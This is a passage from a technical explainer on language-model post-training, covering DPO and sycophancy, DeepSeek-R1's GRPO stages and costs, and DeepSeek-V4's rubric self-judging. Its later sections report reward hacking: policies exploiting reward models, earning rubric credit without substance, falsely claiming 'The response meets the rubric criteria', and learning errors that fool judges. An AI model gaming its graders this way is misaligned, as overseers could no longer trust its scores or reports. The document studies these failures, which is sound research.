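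According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data for the ordinary chat version of OLMo 3 included 125,000 pairs of answers from a strong, larger model and a weak, smaller one, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT and 10,000 from longer conversations. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on the strong-and-weak pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on the judged pairs. The strong-and-weak pairs cost almost nothing to label because they need no judge, but training on them reinforces everything that distinguishes the larger model's answers from the smaller one's, including any faults.

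## DeepSeek-R1: which parts of the method were dropped and which were kept

DPO keeps the preferences and drops the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek started from the opposite choice with two models it released in January 2025. It trained the first, R1-Zero, entirely by reinforcement learning, with rewards that software could compute and no preferences. R1-Zero was very good at mathematics, but its answers were hard to read and it handled general requests poorly. DeepSeek therefore restored most of the omitted parts of RLHF when it trained the second model, R1. The expanded version of the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how it trained both.

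| Part of the method | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | Two rounds |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, in two stages |
| Learned reward model | None | Two, for the last 400 steps |
| Preference labels | None | Yes, from a model |
| Aim of matching people's preferences | None | Yes, for style, language, helpfulness and safety |

Both models start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token.

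### Rewards from rules

R1-Zero was prompted to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It received two equally weighted rewards, a format reward for putting its reasoning inside the right tags and an accuracy reward for answering correctly. For mathematics problems, the model put its final answer in a box, and software compared it with the correct one and gave a 1 or a 0. For programming problems, software ran the code on a set of tests.

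DeepSeek's reasoning problems included 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles, programming contest problems and real software bugs. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. Nobody had to judge R1-Zero's answers, but people had written most of the problems and solutions, often for exams and competitions. A developer in a field without such a collection would have to pay for one.

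A rule also rewards only what it checks. *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment that rewarded only format. The format score rose from 0.438 to a perfect 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining a reward model to keep up with the policy would also have taken more compute and complicated the process. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, with 512 in each of 10,400 steps. That is roughly 20 times as many as InstructGPT generated during PPO, which gives a policy far more chances to find a reward model's mistakes.

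DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer. It found that steps are hard to define, that models judge them unreliably and that human labeling of steps is hard to scale. These reward models also led to reward hacking.

Leaving out SFT was a separate decision. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that worked solutions written by people would limit the model to human ways of reasoning, and that such solutions often omit useful steps such as checking and starting again.

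### How GRPO replaces the critic

PPO compares an answer's reward with the critic's estimate, while GRPO compares it with the rewards of other answers to the same question. For each question $x$, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation.

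Suppose the policy writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433$, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433$, or about −0.58. Training makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely.

DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers per question. If only one of the 16 is correct, that answer's advantage is about 3.87, so rare successes have a strong effect. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from that question. GRPO therefore works best on questions that the policy can answer some of the time.

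The policy then maximizes

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big)\right],$$

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)},\qquad D_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}-1.$$

The clipping is the same as in PPO. The term $D_i$ estimates the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. It is zero when both models give the answer the same probability, and about 0.19 when the policy makes the answer twice as likely as the reference model does.

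DeepSeek used both restraints loosely. InstructGPT's reference model never changed, but DeepSeek replaced its reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's changes but didn't keep it near its starting point. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek set $\epsilon$ to 10, compared with 0.2 for InstructGPT. This made the lower limit on the probability ratio negative. Since the ratio can't be negative, clipping took effect only when a token's probability had risen more than elevenfold. DeepSeek found that a lower setting blocked the updates for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable.

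The critic has to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This is especially hard in a long chain of reasoning, because the model may later correct a mistake and reverse its conclusion. GRPO avoids this prediction, but it assigns the same advantage to every token in the answer. If the model takes useless steps and still gets the right result, training reinforces those steps too.

Removing the critic did more to reduce memory use and tuning than to improve results. DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on a set of mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse when $\lambda$, which controls how much it relies on the critic's later estimates, was set to a common default. With a better value, PPO nearly matched GRPO.

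For networks of 7 billion parameters, removing the critic reduces the earlier estimate of PPO's memory use from 280 gigabytes to 154. Removing the reward model as well, as in R1-Zero's training, reduces it to 140. Generating 16 long answers to every question still takes a lot of computing.

### What R1-Zero could and couldn't do

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Human competitors averaged about 38%.

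R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Accuracy jumped after 8,200 steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

The pretrained model contributed a good deal to this result. DeepSeek says its pretraining data included many written-out solutions in mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. When DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics later improved, but only to 22.3%. A developer is unlikely to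 get R1-Zero's results by applying the same method to a small general model.

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, and its text was hard to read. Its general answers were also weak. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-V3 from the same pretrained model by more conventional means. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 went through SFT and then reinforcement learning to align it with human preferences, and it also learned some reasoning from an early model in the R1 series.

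V3 scored 39.2% on AIME, about half of R1-Zero's score. But it scored 70.0 on the chat test AlpacaEval 2.0, while R1-Zero scored 24.7. V3 also scored 86.1 on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, while R1-Zero scored 46.6. The pretrained model had scored 58.6 on IFEval, so training on verifiable rewards alone had made it worse at following instructions.

### The stages of R1

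DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages and tested the model after each. It called the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

The first stage was SFT on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each problem, and software kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning to sound more natural. A language model then rewrote more examples in the same style, and people checked them. DeepSeek says it chose this style mainly for the product, because users found first-person reasoning more engaging. It also warns that the style may lead people to trust the model too much, and that R1's vivid use of "I" is largely the result of its engineers' choices.

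The second stage was GRPO on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards. To stop the model from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered the coding score. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. This preference was simple enough to write as a rule, so DeepSeek needed neither labels nor a reward model for it.

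For the third stage, DeepSeek used Dev2 to write many solutions to a wider range of reasoning problems and kept the correct ones. Where a rule couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer, acting as a generative reward model that judges correctness rather than preference. DeepSeek found this method resistant to reward hacking when the correct answer was a phrase or a sentence, but much less suitable for long or open-ended writing.

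DeepSeek then ran a second round of SFT on the roughly 600,000 resulting reasoning examples and about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks. Many of the general examples came from V3's SFT data. V3 also wrote out its reasoning for some of them, and human annotators checked the results. This round started from the original pretrained model's weights, not Dev2's, so Dev3 gained Dev2's abilities by training on Dev2's answers.

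The last stage was reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning problems and general requests, which produced the finished R1.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 (first SFT) | Dev2 (reasoning rewards) | Dev3 (second SFT) | R1 (mixed rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), % | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
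| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (difficult chat requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The first stage used a few thousand examples and improved instruction-following more than any later stage did. The resulting model was much worse than R1-Zero at AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small amount of data, but later stages made up the difference. R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). Making the model pleasant to use may have reduced its ability somewhat, much like InstructGPT's alignment tax. But R1 did better than R1-Zero on most other reasoning tests, so SFT did not impose the general limit on reasoning that DeepSeek's researchers had feared.

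### Two learned reward models

DeepSeek trained two reward models for general requests in the last stage, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 preference pairs, none of them about reasoning problems. DeepSeek-V3 supplied the labels, so this part of R1's training was RLAIF.

DeepSeek instructed V3 to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it and correct any mistakes. V3 then assessed the candidates for helpfulness, relevance and concision, and gave one of five verdicts, from A being significantly better to B being significantly better. V3 judged every pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek averaged the results. DeepSeek kept only pairs with an average difference of more than 1, which removed close calls. It also balanced the data so that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall.

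These precautions address position bias and length bias, two of the best-known faults of AI judges. They can't remove other preferences specific to V3, because the same model made all four judgments. Discarding close pairs also gives the reward model fewer examples of the fine distinctions it will need to make once most of the policy's answers are good.

The helpfulness model had the same architecture as R1, with an added output for the score. It scored only the final answer, so that the scoring would interfere less with R1's reasoning.

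The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with model-written answers labeled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. It learned to score each answer on its own instead of learning from pairs, and its score covered the reasoning as well as the final answer, since harmful content can appear in either. DeepSeek doesn't say whether people or a model applied the labels.

Human labels for the 66,000 pairs would have cost $44,000 at $0.67 each, the low price in the Llama 2 estimate, or $660,000 at $10 each, which is more than twice R1's whole computing bill. The saving from using V3 therefore depends heavily on the quality of the human labels it replaced. V3 had also been trained to match human preferences, so R1 benefited from the money spent on that earlier work.

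### Why preference rewards lasted only 400 steps

The last stage ran for 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, the model trained on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards. DeepSeek added general requests and the two reward models only for the final 400, because it had found that more steps with preference rewards could lead to reward hacking.

A figure in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the Nature version of the paper, illustrates the problem. Over about 700 steps of training with the helpfulness model, the reward tends to rise while the share of Codeforces problems that the policy solves at the first attempt tends to fall. The Codeforces axis runs only from 28% to 36%, so the loss was at most about 8 percentage points.

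The figure is weaker evidence of reward hacking than Gao and colleagues' curves, in which the gold model measured what the proxy was supposed to capture. DeepSeek's second curve measures programming, which the helpfulness model was not trained to judge. The policy may have been exploiting the reward model's mistakes, or it may have been losing programming ability while it learned to chat, as InstructGPT lost some of its ability to translate. Either would be a good reason to stop training early, but a better reward model would help in the first case, and more programming problems in the training mixture would help in the second.

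The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives another reason for the order of the stages. It describes reasoning skills as fragile at first and argues that preference rewards became feasible only after the second and third stages had made those skills secure. This is a reasonable interpretation rather than a finding, because DeepSeek didn't test a different order.

DeepSeek's 400 steps of preference training were roughly comparable in scale to all of OpenAI's PPO training for InstructGPT in 2022. If each step used 512 answers, as in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, that comes to about 205,000 answers, compared with InstructGPT's 256,000. Some of R1's answers were probably to reasoning problems, which the reward models didn't score. DeepSeek placed a much longer course of reasoning training before these 400 steps.

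### What the last stage added

The last stage improved chat scores the most. AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME rose by less than two points.

The general requests and their reward models are the most likely cause of these gains, but the evidence is indirect. The stage also used rewards for correct reasoning, format and language, and DeepSeek reports no run without the preference rewards. When DeepSeek trained Dev1 on reasoning rewards to make Dev2, the AlpacaEval score rose by less than 6 points and the ArenaHard score fell by almost 4. More of the same training probably wouldn't have produced the gains of 25 and 17 points seen in this stage.

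The two scores also came from a model, GPT-4 Turbo, which compared R1's answers with another model's and may share some of V3's biases. The overlap is closer for ArenaHard because DeepSeek took the format of V3's judging instructions from that benchmark, so R1 trained against a reward based on much the same kind of comparison as the test. The larger rise on AlpacaEval, which has its own judging procedure, suggests that this similarity doesn't explain all of the improvement.

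Human votes also provide some evidence. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental Gemini model, after an adjustment for style features such as length and formatting. Voters compared the finished R1 with other companies' models, so their votes can't show how much the last stage contributed.

DeepSeek calls both SFT and reinforcement learning indispensable, and it did not conclude that preferences were unnecessary. It writes that where it lacked a reliable reward, it used human annotation to create supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Emma Jordan, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, points out that human preferences are an imperfect basis for a reward because they are subjective.

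### The $294,000 computing bill

DeepSeek first published an estimate of R1's training cost with the Nature article in September 2025. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* notes that the January version didn't include one. The estimate multiplies GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
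| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero accounts for more than two thirds of the total cost. It trained for about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, and R1 trained for about 80 hours on the same number. R1's first training examples came from R1-Zero, so a developer repeating the whole method would need to pay for both.

The preference rewards cost comparatively little. The $82,000 for R1 covers more than the last stage, which used preference rewards for 400 of its 1,700 steps. If those steps took about as long as the others, they cost less than $20,000, or under 7% of the total. DeepSeek limited preference rewards to 400 steps because of reward hacking, and the costs don't suggest that computing was the obstacle.

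The biggest cost missing from R1's bill is the base model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3, or $5.576 million at the same rental price, which is about 19 times R1's bill. Nearly all of that was pretraining. V3's own post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, or about $10,000, excluding what DeepSeek spent on the R1-series model that V3 learned from. R1 and R1-Zero together used nearly 30 times as many hours as V3's post-training, mostly because of long reasoning rather than human preferences.

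V3's reported cost is incomplete too, since it leaves out earlier research and test runs. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

R1's reported cost also leaves out the experiments that came before the final runs. DeepSeek did preparatory work with a 30-billion-parameter model on other GPUs, tried several smaller base models, and abandoned process reward models and a search method borrowed from game-playing programs. Such work can use a lot of computing. According to *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute ran each post-training stage several times, and evaluating the results took a substantial share of the computing.

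The $294,000 also excludes the cost of staff and human annotation. People rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning, checked the rewritten examples and verified general answers in the second round of SFT. The paper credits two researchers with leading data labeling for the whole project. DeepSeek doesn't report the number of annotators or their pay, so the $294,000 isn't evidence that R1 needed little human work.

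Some of the cost also moves to whoever runs the model, who must pay for the extra tokens R1 generates with each answer. On mathematics contests from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% of problems with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 output tokens.

### Reusing R1's reasoning

Later developers could avoid much of this expense by training their models on R1's reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, with no reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size that was instead trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scored 47.0%.

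A developer can also add reinforcement learning to one of these smaller models. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the cost of several such projects. One of them, DeepScaleR, started from a DeepSeek model and used 3,800 GPU-hours, which cost about $4,500.

DeepSeek evaluated the six small models only on mathematics, science and programming. Their training examples were generated before R1's last stage, so the models never learned from answers shaped by the preference rewards used in that stage. A developer who wanted a good general assistant would have to test the models separately for that use, and might need to add preference training.

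## DeepSeek-V4: a model that grades its own answers against rubrics

When DeepSeek trained R1, two separate scalar reward models, which output only a number, scored its answers to general requests. DeepSeek dropped such models for V4, which it released in April 2026. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek (2026) writes that hard-to-verify tasks have traditionally relied on RLHF, which needs extensive human annotation to train a scalar reward model. For V4, the model being trained judged the answers to these tasks itself, using rubrics, and DeepSeek trained it to judge and answer together.

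| | R1 (2025) | V4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for open-ended requests | A number from a reward model | A written judgment guided by a rubric |
| Judge | Two separate reward models | The policy |
| Labels behind the judge | 66,000 pairs labeled by DeepSeek-V3, and 106,000 answers marked safe or unsafe | Human annotations, number not given |
| How different skills come together | A last stage of reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | Distillation from more than ten specialists |

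The point about annotation applies more to Llama 2 than to R1, which used scalar reward models but got its preference labels from V3. V4 drops the separate network that outputs only a number but keeps the reinforcement learning. It also keeps a learned reward model in the broader sense, because DeepSeek trains the judge.

### Specialists first, then one model

V4 comes in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion in total. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding, agentic work and instruction-following. Each went through SFT and then GRPO. The reward came from rules or tests when these could check the result, and otherwise from the rubric judge.

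DeepSeek then combined the specialists through on-policy distillation. A single student model writes an answer, and a specialist, acting as teacher, supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. Training minimizes

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. The student is meant to follow the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the coding specialist on code.

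Suppose the student gives two next tokens a probability of 50% each, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The KL divergence is 0.51. If the student moves to 80% and 20%, it falls to 0.04. The student gets a correction like this at every token, while a rubric reward is one number for the whole answer. A version of the method that needs less computation compares only the probabilities of the token the student generated, but DeepSeek says this often makes training unstable. DeepSeek therefore compared the probabilities of all the tokens in a vocabulary of more than 100,000, and kept the teachers' weights in central storage, loading them only when needed.

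The rubric judge affects the released model indirectly, because the student imitates specialists that earned rubric rewards and can pick up any tricks they learned for getting high scores from the judge. DeepSeek says distillation largely avoids the loss of ability that often comes with mixing rewards in one stage. That would reduce one of the problems seen in InstructGPT and R1, but DeepSeek gives no comparison of the two methods to support the claim.

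### An invented example, from prompt to reward

DeepSeek's description of the judge includes no sample rubric or reward formula, so the following example is only an illustration. It uses the reward formula from *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

A tenant asks for a polite email to a landlord, under 120 words, saying that the boiler broke on Monday and asking when someone will repair it. The policy writes an email, and the same model then judges it.

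| Criterion | Weight | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a repair date | 4 | Yes. It asks the landlord to name a day this week. |
| Says that the boiler broke on Monday | 2 | Yes, in the first sentence. |
| Is polite | 2 | Yes. It thanks the landlord and makes no threats. |
| Is under 120 words | 2 | Yes. It has 96 words. |
| Adds facts the tenant didn't give | −3 | Yes. It mentions a baby in the flat. |

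Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $g_j$ be 1 if the judge answers yes and 0 if not. The reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}=\frac{4+2+2+2-3}{10}=0.7.$$

If three other emails for the same prompt earn 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, the group's average is 0.7. GRPO then gives this email an advantage of zero and makes the best one more likely and the worst one less likely.

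A scalar reward model would give the same email a number such as 1.3, with no reasons. If a developer noticed that the model didn't penalize emails for inventing babies, they would need new comparisons in which such emails lose. With a rubric, the developer can double the penalty for the invention to 6, which cuts this email's reward to 0.4. However, the judge needs more computing than a scalar reward model and can miscount the words. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) addresses the miscounting by letting the judge run short programs for anything a computer can check.

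### DeepSeek's judge of 2025

A year earlier, researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University had built a separate judge of this kind, DeepSeek-GRM, from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*). It reads a prompt and any number of answers, writes the principles that matter for that prompt, criticizes the answers and gives each a score from 1 to 10.

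A small experiment had suggested that the principles were worth training. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, Gemma chose the better answer 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles the researchers had selected because they led to correct verdicts. The last figure shows how much good principles could help, but a developer couldn't select them this way on new data because the selection requires knowing the right answers.

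To train the judge, the researchers first had models judge answers that already had labels. They fine-tuned on the correct judgments, leaving out cases that were always judged correctly. They then used GRPO, with a reward of 1 when the judge gave its top score to the answer labeled as best, and −1 otherwise. The method still needs preference labels, but uses them to teach a model to reason about quality.

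| Judge | Average on four tests of reward models |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model from the same base model | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM without written principles | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments added together | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 judgments | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 |

With one judgment per comparison, DeepSeek-GRM was only 1.3 points better than the scalar model and was worse at picking correct answers to checkable questions (59.8 against 66.7). Its main advantage is that a developer can sample several judgments and combine them, while a scalar model always gives the same answer the same score. But the best result used 32 judgments, and the researchers needed another scalar reward model to choose which 16 to keep.

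The 2025 results give some reason to doubt DeepSeek's expectation that V4's reasoning ability will make its scoring "highly robust". On 300 test examples, R1 was a worse judge than a 236-billion-parameter model that had been through only the fine-tuning stage of judge training. Reasoning well about mathematics evidently didn't make R1 a good judge of everything else. The researchers also left training a policy against DeepSeek-GRM for future work.

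### The claim about human annotations

According to DeepSeek, V4's method "achieves superior performance with only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The report's account of the method doesn't specify how many annotations there were, what they cost, what the annotators did, who wrote the rubrics or what the performance is superior to. It also includes no ablation, meaning a run with the judge removed or replaced. The model card that DeepSeek (2026) published with V4 adds only that the company's research team produced the question-and-answer data by hand or automatically, and that a small part may be based on user input.

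V4's benchmark scores can't show how the rubric judge compares with a scalar reward model, because DeepSeek also changed the architecture and the way it combines skills. A fair test would train one specialist with the rubric judge and another with a scalar reward model, using the same annotations, and then repeat both with more annotations. The closest result DeepSeek has published is the 1.3-point difference from 2025, which concerns only judging.

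The claim is plausible for narrow tasks. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the investment company Vanguard trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. A fixed model applied the rubric throughout training. At $50 per example, the highest price in Sarr's range, the experts' grading would cost about $5,000.

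Combining the rubric with an automatic measure of the search results improved retrieval by up to 6% over pass-or-fail rewards, partly because GRPO needs rewards that differ within a group. Rewards differed in 44% of groups with the combined measure, but in only 6.5% with pass-or-fail rewards. However, the automatic measure accounts for some of the gain, and V4 has to handle far more than search queries.

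### Who writes the rubrics

Many other developers now work with rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the method to Constitutional AI, which applied the same principles to every prompt, and groups OpenAI's deliberative alignment with it. Newer methods use a rubric written for each prompt, and some revise it as the policy changes. Researchers at Meta and Scale AI have published experiments with rubric rewards, though these don't show how either company trains its products. One of the Meta papers, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), also cites the developers of the Chinese model Kimi for using rubrics to grade writing.

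Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, but models write the rubrics in most large collections. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared human-written and model-written rubrics in *RubricBench*. They took 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences and had people write a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Each judge model then chose between the answers under three conditions: using no rubric, using a rubric it wrote itself, and using the human-written rubric.

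| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Some judges did worse than guessing because the researchers had deliberately included pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. But a policy in training tends to produce bad answers like these, so the test is relevant to rewards.

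One prompt in the test asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total scores higher. Sampling more rubrics didn't help, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32.

A poor rubric can be worse than none. In *C2* (2026), a Qwen3 model judged 61.0% of pairs of answers correctly without a rubric, 74.7% with good rubrics it had written itself and 49.3% with bad ones. In an example from *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a rubric has one criterion for naming the correct capital of Australia and two for style, so a stylish wrong answer gets two thirds of the marks and a plain "Canberra" gets one third.

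Models write much better rubrics when they have good material to work from. Goel and colleagues had a model read a published research paper, state the research problem, and list what a good plan for solving it must include. Machine learning experts judged 84% of the criteria to be at least necessary for a good plan. The rubrics still relied on human expertise, which the researchers had already supplied by writing the paper.

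### Credit without substance

A policy can exploit even a good rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and the more accurate gpt-oss-120b in others. Every 25 training steps, three frontier models checked the criteria that the policy had newly earned credit for.

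With the weak judge on medical questions, all three models rejected 39% of the new credit early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred a statement that the answer never made, or gave credit for mentioning the right topic. Splitting compound criteria would help with the first kind of mistake but would make the rubrics longer.

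A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Training on medical questions with the stronger judge produced a policy that the three frontier models preferred to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, because these are easier to list than all the ways it could go wrong. Models wrote these rubrics, but even in HealthBench, criteria for what to include carry 76% of the weight. The final judges were also models, and the researchers ran each training setup only once.

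A policy can also raise its score by claiming that its answer meets the rubric. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, one model that Wang and colleagues trained described a derivation without giving one, claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of this model's answers. When the researchers told the same judge to ignore claims of compliance and regrade the flagged answers, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

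That model started from SFT on a teacher's answers. A model that started from on-policy distillation, with a teacher that could see the rubric, made such claims in only 1.7% of answers. V4's recipe puts distillation after the reinforcement learning, where it would copy bad behavior that had already been learned, so this result isn't evidence for that recipe.

Here too, a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. Liu and Wang found that, among rubric judges that compare answers in pairs, the most accurate one produced a policy that claimed to have complied and that followed precise instructions less well than before training.

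### When judge and policy are one model

Using one model for both jobs saves the developer from training and storing a second very large network. The judge can also improve as the policy does, which may keep it from going out of date as Llama 2's reward models did.

Self-judging can also work. Goel and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. Only the judge saw the rubric, which made judging easier than planning. But the judge failed to penalize complicated plans, a typical weakness of rubrics. Experts preferred the trained model's plans overall in 70% of comparisons, but found them more feasible in only 36%. After about 120 steps, the judge's scores kept rising, but scores from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, no longer kept pace. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100.

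*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a much worse outcome. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained with DPO on those judgments. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Judge models from other model families also accepted more of its wrong answers after training, so the model had learned to make errors that look right to models in general.

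Zhou also shows when this can happen. Let $a$ be the share of correct answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge overestimates the policy by

$$(1-a)f-am\;\le\;1-a.$$

At 20% accuracy, the overestimate can be at most 80 percentage points, and it was about 74. Accuracy was so low because the model had to answer without reasoning. When it could reason first, it got 84% right and the overestimate was only 9 points. V4 is far more capable, but DeepSeek uses the rubric judge for tasks where nobody can easily measure how often the judge is wrong.

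The most effective remedy was to make the judge produce its own answer before assessing the policy's, which reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. DeepSeek took a similar precaution when V3 labeled pairs for R1, but doesn't mention one when describing V4's judge. The remedy is also harder to apply to essays, because two good essays needn't match.

Neither experiment trained the judge jointly with the policy on rubrics, as DeepSeek did. The added risk is easiest to see in the model of a judge's score used in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026),

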